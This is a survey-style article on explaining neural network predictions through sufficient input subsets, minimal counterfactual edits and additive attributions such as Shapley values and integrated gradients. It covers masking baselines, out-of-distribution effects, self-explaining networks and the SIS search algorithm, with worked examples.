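# Sufficient input subsets and minimal counterfactual edits as explanations of neural network predictions

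## Three ways to explain one prediction

A sufficient input subset is a small part of an input that is enough for a trained neural network to give the same output as it gave for the whole. A minimal counterfactual edit changes the input as little as possible while making the network give a different output. Researchers developed both, mostly since 2017, to explain single predictions of models too complicated to read directly. The more familiar kind of explanation gives each part of the input a number, and much of the interest in subsets and edits comes from what these numbers can leave out.

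These explanations treat a trained network as a function *f* that takes an input *x* with features $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and returns a number $f(x)$. A feature is a unit of the input that someone can keep, remove or change, such as a word, an image patch or a column in a table. Whoever explains the prediction chooses the unit, which need not be the one the network uses internally. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used whole words for text and patches of similar pixels for images, whatever input the classifier took. They also noted that this choice limits what an explanation can show. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain the label, because the tone is in every patch.

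*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines a decision as $f(x) \geq \tau$, meaning that the model's output reaches a threshold τ. With several classes, *f* can be the probability of the winning class. In one of the paper's experiments, *f* scored how favourably a beer review described the aroma, and a score of 0.85 or more counted as positive. An explanation depends on τ because features that are enough to keep the output at or above 0.85 may not be enough to keep it at or above 0.99.

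These explanations are local, meaning they concern one input rather than the whole model. A person can ask how much each feature contributed to the prediction, which features are enough to keep it, or what is the smallest change to the input that would flip it.

These are three different questions. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) illustrates the difference between the first two with two invented loan cases. In one, a model approves an applicant who has an income of at least 65,000 and debts of at most 30% of income. Those two facts are nearly enough to determine the decision, since only 2% of all applicants who share them get a different one. They therefore answer the question "which features are enough?". In the other case, the model sets an interest rate of 8%. The applicant's low debts take 3 points off the rate and a short credit history adds 11.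 A list of the two features alone would not show that they move the rate in opposite directions. Rejected applicants can't learn what to do next from either kind of answer. They need an edit that would change the decision. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a lender turns down someone who earns £30,000 a year and would have accepted the same person at £45,000.

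### Scores that add up

An additive attribution gives one score $\phi_i$ to each feature, and the scores should sum to the difference between the prediction and the output on a baseline:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

The baseline $x'$ is the input with every feature masked, or replaced with a value meant to carry no information. For images, a common choice is a black picture. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods share one form, $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 if it is not. This form has no term for interactions between features, so adding "not" to a sentence changes *g* by the same amount whether or not "bad" is there, even though the effect of "not" in English depends on the words it modifies.

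LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of the input by switching off random groups of features, runs the model on each copy, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It then fits a linear function to the results, using no more than a set number of features so that a person can read it. The coefficients are the features' scores. LIME needs no access to the model's internals. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if the model is strongly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Lundberg and Lee pointed out that LIME chooses its weights by rule of thumb, and that with those weights the scores need not sum to the prediction. Koriche and colleagues found in 2026 that the scores systematically fail to do so in practice, which means the linear function's value at the original input differs from the model's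 output.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players, and the payoff is a value function $v(S)$, the model's output when only the features in the set *S* stay and the rest are removed in some stated way. With *N* for the set of all *n* features, the score is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

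The bracket is the marginal effect of adding feature *i* to *S*. The fraction in front is the probability that, if the features arrive in random order, exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*. So the Shapley value is a feature's average marginal effect over all orders of arrival. It is the only rule that meets four conditions: (1) the scores always sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, (2) interchangeable features score the same, (3) a feature that never changes anything scores zero, and (4) the scores for a weighted sum of two value functions are the same weighted sum of their scores. An exact calculation requires $v$ for all $2^n$ sets. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so software usually relies on sampling or on the structure of a particular kind of model. Lundberg and Lee also worked out which weights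 make a LIME-style regression return exactly the Shapley values.

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, starts from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one nudges a feature. The gradient at the input alone can mislead. Take a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although *x* is the whole reason the output is 1. The remedy is to add up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

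$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

These scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the line approximate the integral. The 2017 paper also claimed that only this method satisfies certain axioms. Other researchers have since found counterexamples to its uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) offers four replacement results, each limited to a stated class of methods.

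Two methods can give different scores that both sum to the change in output. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns all of this increase to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value assigns half to each feature, because changing either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective". That seems right, because requiring the scores to sum to the total barely constrains how it is divided among the features.

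### A model with eight inputs

The three questions are easier to keep apart with a model small enough to check by hand. One such model has three features, *a*, *b* and *c*, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if *c* is 1 or if *a* and *b* are both 1, and 0 otherwise.

| *a* | *b* | *c* | output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
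| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is the last row, *a* = *b* = *c* = 1, and the baseline is the first, *a* = *b* = *c* = 0. The prediction counts as kept if the output is still 1.

How much did each feature contribute? The Shapley values are 2/3 for *c* and 1/6 each for *a* and *b*. Which features are enough? There are two answers with nothing to spare: *c* alone, or *a* and *b* together without *c*. What is the smallest change that flips the output? No single change does it. Someone has to set *c* to 0 and also set either *a* or *b* to 0. So *c* has by far the highest score and is enough by itself, and yet changing *c* alone achieves nothing. (Integrated gradients has no answer here until somebody decides what the model does between 0 and 1, since a table of eight rows has no gradients.)

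A different row gives different answers. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses the same function as an example but explains the input *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0, where the output is 0. The only minimal set that guarantees this output is *b* and *c*, and changing either of them to 1 flips the output. Additive scores against the all-zero baseline are zero for every feature, because only *a* differs from the baseline and changing it alone makes no difference in output for the scores to divide up.

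### Where sets and edits came from

Counterfactual explanations entered the field from law and philosophy. Wachter and colleagues were writing about whether the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They argued that a person affected by such a decision mostly wants to understand it, contest it, and learn what would have to change for a better result. None of these aims requires an account of the model's internal logic. They borrowed the idea of the "closest possible world" from philosophical work on counterfactual statements, such as David Lewis's, and proposed finding the smallest change to the facts under which the model would have returned something else. They left open how to measure closeness, and they thought several different edits would often help more than the single nearest one, because the nearest may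 involve something the person cannot change.

An anchor is a rule on feature values under which the prediction stays the same with high probability. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who had invented LIME, developed anchors because they were dissatisfied with it. Their workshop paper *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) introduced the idea. In one of its examples, a model of people's earnings almost always predicted $50,000 or less for anyone with no education beyond high school, whatever the other columns contained. *Anchors* (2018) presents the full version and opens with a sentiment model and the sentence "This movie is not bad." LIME gives "not" a positive weight in this sentence, but the list of weights doesn't show where that stops applying, so a reader might wrongly assume that "not" is also positive in "not good". The anchor is the pair "not" and "bad". When both words are present, the model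 predicts "positive" at least 95% of the time, and when either is missing, the rule does not apply.

Later in 2018, Carter and colleagues at MIT introduced sufficient input subsets (SIS), sets of features that are enough to preserve a model's decision when everything else is masked. Other methods look for a few features whose removal changes the decision. Carter and colleagues argued that these methods can pick out adversarial artifacts (odd patterns that happen to disrupt the network), and that their results still depend on the rest of the input. This objection is reasonable for someone auditing a model to see which evidence is enough for a decision. It matters less to a rejected applicant, who can do little with a list of entries sufficient for rejection, and whose next application will contain all the other entries too.

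Researchers who apply formal logic to machine learning use different names for these two kinds of explanation. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines a sufficient reason as a set of features that, when fixed, keeps the prediction the same whatever values the other features take, and a contrastive reason as a set of features that can change the prediction when altered. The literature also uses "abductive explanation" and "prime implicant explanation" for sufficient reasons.

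### True of the model, or convincing to a person

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers often conflated the two. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation of it may be worse than no explanation.

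The opposite combination, an accurate explanation that looks implausible, can be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. This matched the training data, where "Posting" occurred in 22% of the examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. Someone who judged the explanation by how sensible it looked would have rated it poorly and missed the fault in the classifier.

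For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness. They also rule out user performance. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would be false. Jacovi and Goldberg also thought perfect faithfulness was unattainable and asked for measures of degree. Researchers have not yet agreed on such measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers assess faithfulness only through proxies, whose results can vary with the task and the model, and calls this an open validation problem.

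Sets and edits have a limited advantage here. To check an edit, one runs the model on the edited input, and to check a sufficient set, one masks the other features and sees whether the output still reaches τ. No single run outputs a Shapley value of 1/6, so none can confirm it. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) make a similar distinction in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*. They consider it very hard to show that feature scores reflect the model, but fairly trivial to show this for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err, because the prediction either changed or it did not.

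But the check covers only inputs and outputs, while faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense is about the model's reasoning. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that their subsets show which information a model uses and are not meant to summarise what the model does with it. For a sufficient set, the check also depends on what replaces the removed features, because most networks cannot run on an input with features missing.

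## What it means to keep some features and remove the rest

If an explanation identifies 40 of an image's 784 pixels as sufficient, the other 744 still need values, and the model's output may depend on which values are used. Training usually produces only the model *f*, not a value function $v(S)$ for a subset of features *S*. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) requires $v(S)$ to ignore every feature outside *S* and to agree with *f* when *S* contains every feature. The paper lists 26 explanation methods that depend on such a function, which they construct in more than a dozen ways. The claim that a set of features is sufficient is neither true nor false until one of these constructions is chosen.

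### Three senses of "enough"

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, sort the definitions in use into three groups. Let $\hat y(x)$ be the class that the model predicts for *x*, and let $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ be the input that takes the features in *S* from *x* and all the others from some other input *z*. A set *S* is sufficient under a fixed baseline $x'$ if

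$$\hat y(x_S; x'_{\bar S}) = \hat y(x).$$

It is sufficient with probability δ under a sampling distribution *D* if

$$\Pr_{z \sim D}\bigl[\hat y(z) = \hat y(x) \mid z_S = x_S\bigr] \ge \delta.$$

And it is sufficient for every value of the rest if

$$\hat y(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = \hat y(x) \quad \text{for all } z \in Z.$$

*Z* can contain every possible input, but for images researchers often limit it to inputs in which no pixel differs from *x* by more than a small ε. If a threshold defines the prediction, "the output is at least τ" replaces the equality in all three.

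In the three-feature model, whether the set {*a*} is sufficient depends on the test. Under the zero baseline, *b* and *c* become 0, the output drops to 0, and {*a*} fails. If *b* and *c* instead each stay at 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise become 0, four inputs are equally likely, and only *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0 gives output 0. The prediction therefore holds in 3/4 of cases, which is enough for δ = 0.7 but not for δ = 0.95. This is not much higher than 5/8, the share of the model's eight rows that give output 1 when no features are kept. {*a*} also fails the worst-case test, because of the same input that gives output 0. The sets {*c*} and {*a*, *b*} pass all three tests.

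Trained networks show the same disagreement. Bassan and colleagues ran the anchors method on a network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and tested whether the resulting sets were sufficient in each sense. The prediction stayed the same under worst-case changes to the other pixels for 97.5% of images, under random values for 91.1%, and under zeros for only 16.1%. The worst-case test was probably the easiest because it let each pixel change by at most 0.12, while the other two tests replaced pixels altogether. If no change within that limit alters the prediction, even the empty set is sufficient in this sense, so a high score may be little evidence that the chosen pixels matter.

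The three senses also differ in how much computation they take to check. A fixed baseline takes one run of the model, a sampling distribution takes many, and the worst case requires a proof. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes the standard procedure for the worst case, which starts with all the features and tries removing them one at a time. After each removal, a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network, checks whether the remaining features still guarantee the prediction within the allowed region. If they do not, the procedure puts the feature back.

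This yields a minimal set, because a set that works for every value of the removed features still works when more features are added. With a fixed baseline, adding a feature can change the output. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise, the input is (1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0). Keeping no features gives (0, 0) and an output of 1, but keeping only the first feature gives (1, 0) and an output of 0. Finding the smallest sufficient set is much harder than finding a minimal one. Bassan and colleagues proved that for common networks it is NP-complete even with a fixed baseline, so no known method is fast on all cases, and it is probably harder still under the other two senses of sufficiency.

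*Unifying Formal Explanations* treats the worst case as the probabilistic definition with δ = 1. The two are equivalent as long as *D* gives every value some chance of occurring. The paper also reports the common criticism that the worst-case definition is far too strict. A single combination of the other features, however unlikely, is enough to disqualify a set.

### What goes in the gaps

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write the common ways of removing features as one formula,

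$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{z_{\bar S} \sim q}\bigl[f(x_S; z_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where *q* is the distribution of the replacement values. For a fixed baseline, *q* puts all its weight on one point.

Zero is the easiest replacement to use, but it assumes that zero means the feature is absent. That is reasonable for MNIST, where the border of every image is already zero, but not for a column of incomes. The mean is just as easy to use and usually less extreme, and Carter and colleagues use it for SIS. But the mean can be a value that no real input has, such as 0.5 in a column of zeros and ones. It can also keep information about the removed feature. According to *Inpainting Insights* (2026), LIME by default fills a removed image patch with the patch's own average colour, so the prediction of a model that relies on colour may hardly change. *Inpainting Insights* fills the patch with generated content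 instead.

Sampling from the marginal distribution means taking the removed values from real data without regard to the kept ones. It needs many runs, and it treats the kept and removed features as unrelated, so it can produce unrealistic inputs, such as a five-year-old with a mortgage. Conditional sampling takes only values that go with the kept features. This makes the inputs realistic, but hardly any rows in a dataset match on many features at once, so one has to model the data, and Lin and colleagues describe the available procedures as complex and error-prone. Generative infilling uses a neural network to do roughly the same thing as conditional sampling for images or text.

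Suppose that in the data *b* always equals *a*, that *c* is independent of both, and that each is 1 half the time. For the set {*a*}, the rules then disagree completely:

| Replacement | Values of *b* and *c* | Does the output stay 1? |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 and 0 | no |
| mean | 1/2 and 1/2 | the model has no output here |
| marginal | each 0 or 1, independently | in 3/4 of cases |
| conditional on *a* = 1 | *b* is 1, *c* is 0 or 1 | always |

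The result in the last row comes from the correlation between *a* and *b* in the data. Conditional sampling would make {*a*} sufficient even if the model simply output *b* and never used *a*. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues for marginal sampling on these grounds. Setting a feature to see what the model does is an intervention, and it breaks the correlations that conditional sampling preserves.

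Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, thought that marginal and conditional sampling both have their uses. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from four features, leaving out body mass index. Shapley values based on marginal sampling gave body mass index no credit, while those based on conditional sampling gave it some because it correlates with features the model uses. With loan data, they reset hypothetical applicants' highest-scoring features to the average, and the predicted odds of default fell much further when the scores came from marginal sampling. Conditional sampling did better on a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, ranking more of those 40 near the top.

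The claim that some features are enough for a network is about the network itself, which is a reason to use marginal sampling. But the network then has to run on inputs that could never occur. Lin and colleagues prove that two models which agree on all realistic inputs get the same $v(S)$ under conditional sampling, but may get different values under a baseline or marginal sampling. Other researchers have used this difference to build models that hide their use of a sensitive feature from LIME and from Shapley values.

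### Inputs unlike the training data

Half-black photographs and sentences full of placeholders look nothing like most training data, so the output may reflect the mask more than the kept features. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes an image classifier that correctly predicted "tumor" from a brain scan. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changed the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Masking pushed the model's predictions towards "healthy" in general. On such a model, a sufficient set for "tumor" might have to include irrelevant tissue to offset the mask's effect, while almost any few patches could be sufficient for "healthy".

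*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues against explaining a model with inputs unlike its training data, because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. On such inputs, the output depends heavily on other things, such as the random starting weights. For example, if a model classifies the sentiment of single words, removing the word leaves only a placeholder, which never occurred in the training data. Every explanation of this model uses its output on that placeholder, even though no data shaped that output. The usual objection is different: nobody can tell whether the output changed because information disappeared or because the input became strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal reject that objection for a single trained network, where they see no ambiguity because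 replacing the features caused the change.

Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019, ten times each on two classification tasks. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, in five ways, and compared accuracy. Accuracy fell relatively little when they replaced the words with placeholders or blocked the network's attention to them. Setting the words' internal vectors to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than placeholders did. Averaging over plausible substitute words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. That last result doesn't show that plausible words make unrealistic inputs, because a plausible substitute can change what a sentence means, and then the model should change its answer.

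Their remedy was to add a copy of each training example with 50% to 95% of its words masked. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets but raised accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points. It also changed how sufficient the best word sets appeared. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, a random search found small sets of words that preserved all of an ordinary model's confidence. For models trained with masked copies, confidence fell by about 15 points even with the best sets the search found. Some of the apparent sufficiency on SNLI therefore came from how ordinary models behaved on masked text. These scores changed much less on the other datasets.

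Sridhar and colleagues propose a method that takes less computation than retraining and suits models that can't be retrained. They fit a linear correction to the model's outputs so that predictions on masked inputs better match those on intact ones. Across medical images, text and tables, this often reduced the bias more than retraining did. The correction can cancel a general tendency to predict "healthy", but it changes only the outputs, so it can't restore evidence that the network has already lost.

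### Realistic infilling

One way to avoid strange inputs is to fill the gaps with content that could plausibly have been there. For images, the original anchors method pastes the kept patches onto other photographs. David, Keane and Noh (2019), in *GANchors*, instead used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce images like those in a dataset. They searched for generated images that matched the kept patches and used them to fill in the rest of the picture. On MNIST, with each digit divided into 15 patches, the average anchor shrank from 4.2 patches to 1.63, and precision rose from 98.2% to 99.3%. Each explanation took 1.62 minutes, compared with 0.08 minutes for the original method and 35 minutes for their first version.

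The two precision figures come from different sampling distributions, so they can't show which anchors are better. David and colleagues raise a less favorable explanation for the smaller size, which is another case of the weakness of conditional sampling. If a kept patch contains a curve that occurs only in handwritten 2s, the GAN will complete a 2, and the classifier will predict "2" whether or not it relies on that curve.

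*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker example, a model that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the snow is removed, the infilling network paints in more snow to match the rest of the picture. It also paints snow where the dog was if the dog is removed, so neither edit rids the image of the feature the model relies on.

Simpler ways of replacing removed features also seem to have drawbacks. In tests with 11 kinds of replacement and over 20,000 explanations, those that removed more information also moved images further from the training data. Most replacements still produced confident predictions when they covered the entire image, so a network may not treat an image as blank even if it looks blank to a person. Picard and colleagues therefore compute a separate baseline for each network, an image that brings the input to its last layer close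 to zero. This gave a better trade-off between removing information and staying close to the training data, though the baseline image varies greatly between networks.

Even with better image generators, infilling becomes less dependable as more of the image is replaced. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a newer kind of generator, to edit the image towards the classifier's second-choice class. It replaces at most half of the image, because beyond that the generator often just adds another object. Sufficient subsets commonly keep far less than half of the image, so they require more infilling than this. Repeating the work with a different generator is a partial safeguard. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which removes objects from scenes to see how descriptions change, did this with a generator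 of another design, and its main finding held.

### Networks that output their own sufficient set

Sufficient Subset Training (SST), which Bassan, Eliav and Gur presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, changes the network rather than the replacement. The network has two outputs: the usual prediction, and a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. The features that score at least 0.5 form the set *S*. During training, every input passes through the network twice, the second time with the features outside *S* replaced. Training minimises

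$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}.$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions, and the second penalises any difference between the first-pass and second-pass predictions. The third is the sum of the feature scores. Without it, the network could minimise the second term by keeping every feature. The replacement can follow any of the three senses of sufficiency: a fixed baseline, random values, or a search for the small changes that most alter the prediction.

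For images, Bassan and colleagues mainly tested the worst-case version, with changes of up to 0.12 per pixel. Each cell below gives the average set size as a share of the image, followed by how often the prediction stayed the same.

| Dataset | Anchors | SIS | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 9.0%; 97.5% | 2.4%; 98.1% | 1.4%; 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 20.9%; 86.5% | 0.9%; 84.6% | 13.0%; 90.4% |
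| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 20.3%; 88.9% | 0.2%; 77.3% | 0.5%; 80.9% |

After training, SST is much faster than anchors or SIS. An ImageNet explanation took about two minutes with anchors, over four with SIS, and a fraction of a millisecond with SST. With SST, accuracy rose by 0.15 points on MNIST but fell by 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet. On SNLI, with placeholders for the removed words, SST's sets kept the prediction 95.9% of the time, against 49.3% for SIS, but SST's sets were three times as large, at 39% of the text. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (Bassan, Gur and colleagues, 2025) applied the design to event logs from banks and IT departments. It was again faster than anchors, and its sets were more often sufficient.

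The comparison somewhat favors SST, because the other methods explained ordinary networks while SST explained networks trained on masked inputs. Hase and colleagues had already shown how much difference such training can make.

Some of the sets are also suspiciously small. With the other pixels set to random values, SST kept the prediction on 99.1% of MNIST images using 0.65% of the pixels, or about five. Five pixels can hardly show the shape of a digit. But the network picks them after processing the whole image, so it could learn to encode its answer in which pixels it picks, and the training objective would reward that. The set would then pass every test of sufficiency without being the evidence behind the prediction. SST also can't explain a network already in use without retraining it, unless the network was trained this way from the start.

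## Sufficient input subsets

The search for sufficient input subsets (SIS) works on any trained network, because it only has to run the network on masked copies of the input. Carter and colleagues designed it to find more than one set where there is more than one. A review may praise a beer's aroma in two separate sentences, for example, and either might be enough for a high predicted score. Let $x_S$ be the input in which the features in *S* keep their values and a mask replaces the rest. The search should return a collection of sets $S_1, \dots, S_K$, with no feature in more than one of them, that meets three conditions:

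1. Each set is enough: $f(x_{S_k}) \geq \tau$ for every *k*.
2. No set can shrink: no smaller set inside $S_k$ also reaches τ.
3. What remains is not enough: $f(x_R) < \tau$, where *R* contains every feature outside the collection.

A review of 100 words has about $10^{30}$ subsets, too many to test. The search therefore removes features one at a time and never reverses a removal, which meets the second condition only approximately.

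### How the search works

The search consists of three routines. BackSelect starts with all the available features and masks them one by one until none is left. At each step it runs the model once for every feature still in *S*, with that feature masked too. It then permanently masks the one whose absence leaves the output highest:

$$i^* = \underset{i \in S}{\arg\max}\; f(x_{S \setminus \{i\}}).$$

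Features that count against the prediction tend to go first, and the ones that the output most depends on tend to go last.

FindSIS starts from the fully masked input and restores features in the reverse of this order, beginning with the last one masked, until the output reaches τ. The restored features are the SIS. SIScollection then masks that set. If the output still reaches τ, it runs both routines again on the remaining features; otherwise it stops.

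BackSelect masks every feature instead of stopping when the output first falls below τ, because the output can rise above τ again as it masks more features. This happened with one handwritten 9 when τ was 0.7. Stopping at the first drop there would have given a larger set that was harder to interpret.

The example model outputs 1 if *a* and *b* are both 1 or if *c* is 1. With the input *a* = *b* = *c* = 1, a mask of zeros and ties broken alphabetically, the first run of BackSelect goes like this:

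| Features left | Output if one more goes | BackSelect masks |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 1 without *a*, 1 without *b*, 1 without *c* | *a* |
| *b*, *c* | 1 without *b*, 0 without *c* | *b* |
| *c* | 0 without *c* | *c* |

FindSIS restores *c* first, and the output becomes 1, so the first set is {*c*}. With *c* masked, *a* and *b* still give an output of 1, so a second round begins. Masking either of them now gives 0. FindSIS restores one, which leaves the output at 0, and then the other, which raises it to 1, so the second set is {*a*, *b*}. With every feature masked, the output is 0, so the search stops and returns {*c*} and {*a*, *b*}, the input's two minimal sufficient sets.

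On an input with *p* features, BackSelect runs the model *p* + (*p* − 1) + … + 1 times, or about $p^2/2$ times, so finding *k* sets takes on the order of $p^2k$ runs. The runs within a step are independent, so hardware that can do them all at once reduces the waiting time to about *pk* steps.

BackSelect can detect interactions between features because it works backwards from the full input. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if two particular words, out of 100, are both present. A search that started from nothing and added the most helpful word each time couldn't tell which word to add first, because no single word changes the output. BackSelect starts from the full text, where masking either of the two words drops the output to 0, so it keeps both until the other 98 are gone.

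### What the search guarantees

Carter and colleagues prove that masking any single feature in a returned set lowers the output below τ. FindSIS stops at the first set whose output reaches τ, so the output for the previous set, which has one feature fewer, is below τ. BackSelect produced that smaller set from the returned one by masking the feature whose absence left the output highest, so masking any other feature would also leave the output below τ.

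The second condition is stricter than this, because it requires every smaller subset to be insufficient, not just those with one feature fewer. Suppose a model outputs 1 if *a* is 1 and *b* equals *c*, with the same input and mask as before. Keeping *a* alone is enough, since *b* and *c* are then both 0. But masking any one feature of the full input gives 0, so the three features tie in BackSelect's first step. If it masks *a* first, the output stays 0 as it masks the others, and the search returns all three features. No single feature can be removed from that set, but *b* and *c* can be removed together, so the set fails the second condition.

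The search isn't guaranteed to find the smallest sufficient set either. In the example model, it would find {*a*, *b*} before {*c*} if it broke the first tie by masking *c*. This limitation is reasonable, since no known method finds the smallest set quickly in every case.

A second proposition is that masking every feature in the collection brings the model's output below τ, which follows directly from the stopping rule. If masking can never raise the output, then every sufficient set, including any the search missed, shares at least one feature with the collection. A set that shared none would lie entirely within the remaining features, so the output on those features alone would be at least τ, contradicting the proposition.

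For some simple kinds of model the search separates alternatives from joint requirements exactly. If the output is the maximum of several functions, and each needs all of its own separate group of features to reach τ, the search returns each group as a set. If the output is the minimum of such functions, it returns one set containing all the groups. (For a linear model the first set is just the features with the largest contributions, so it adds little to a list of scores.)

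The groups in these results do not overlap, so the search loses information when minimal sufficient sets share features. Consider a model that outputs 1 if *a* and *b* are both 1, or if *b* and *c* are both 1. The input *a* = *b* = *c* = 1 has two minimal sufficient sets, {*a*, *b*} and {*b*, *c*}. If BackSelect breaks the tie between *a* and *c* by masking *a* first, the search finds {*b*, *c*} and masks it. Only *a* is left, the output is 0, and the search stops. A reader would conclude that *a* played no part. If BackSelect masked *c* first, the search would find {*a*, *b*} and *c* would look irrelevant. Either way, the reader would not learn that *b* belongs to every sufficient set.

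Carter and colleagues require disjoint sets to keep the search feasible and the result short enough to read. For example, if a prediction requires any 10 of 20 features, it has 184,756 minimal sufficient sets, but at most two of them can be disjoint. Overlapping sets are common in images, however, so a single returned set is weak evidence that no other minimal sufficient set exists.

If the fully masked input already reaches τ, no feature is needed and the search returns no set. Carter and colleagues regard such a prediction as a default because the model would make it for a great many inputs, so it is hard to say what in this one is responsible. If a lender's model rejects the average applicant, and masking replaces each feature with its average, then SIS can explain approvals but not rejections, even though rejected applicants are the most likely to ask for an explanation.

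### The experiments of 2018

The first experiments used small networks of types that newer designs have since replaced. One was an LSTM, which processes text one word at a time. It was trained on 70,000 beer reviews to predict the reviewer's rating of the aroma on a scale from 0 to 1. Carter and colleagues explained the predictions for reviews that scored at least 0.85 and compared SIS with three rankings of the words: LIME, integrated gradients, and the drop in output when one word alone is masked.

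In the comparison at equal length, each ranking contributed as many top words as the SIS contained. These words alone often left the output far below 0.85. In the comparison at equal sufficiency, FindSIS added words in the order of each ranking until the output reached 0.85:

| Order of words | Median share of the review | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| SIS | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| Masking one word at a time | 5.1% | 18.3% |
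| LIME | 7.2% | 84.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7% | 89.7% |

SIS unsurprisingly found the shortest sets, since its search tries to minimise their length. The comparison also put integrated gradients at a disadvantage. That method gave 100 scores per word, one for each number in the network's internal representation of the word, and Carter and colleagues added up their absolute values, so a word that strongly lowered the predicted rating could rank as high as one that raised it. The result for masking one word at a time is more informative, because that ranking ignores interactions between words yet produced sets only slightly longer than those from SIS. Interactions therefore probably mattered little in most of these reviews.

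The evidence for the mask, which was the average of all the words' embedding vectors, is also incomplete. Carter and colleagues tested it on one word at a time, while a typical SIS leaves 96% of the review masked. In 10,000 trials, replacing a randomly chosen word with this average changed the output about as little as substituting a random word. Deleting the word or using a vector of zeros changed it more.

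In 994 of the reviews, people had marked the sentences that described the aroma. Keeping only those sentences preserved the network's output in some reviews but not in others. In one review, the output fell from 0.93 to 0.63. The SIS tended to lie inside the marked sentences when those sentences preserved the output (correlation 0.49). So the network often relied on different parts of the text than a person would, and the SIS reflected the parts the network used.

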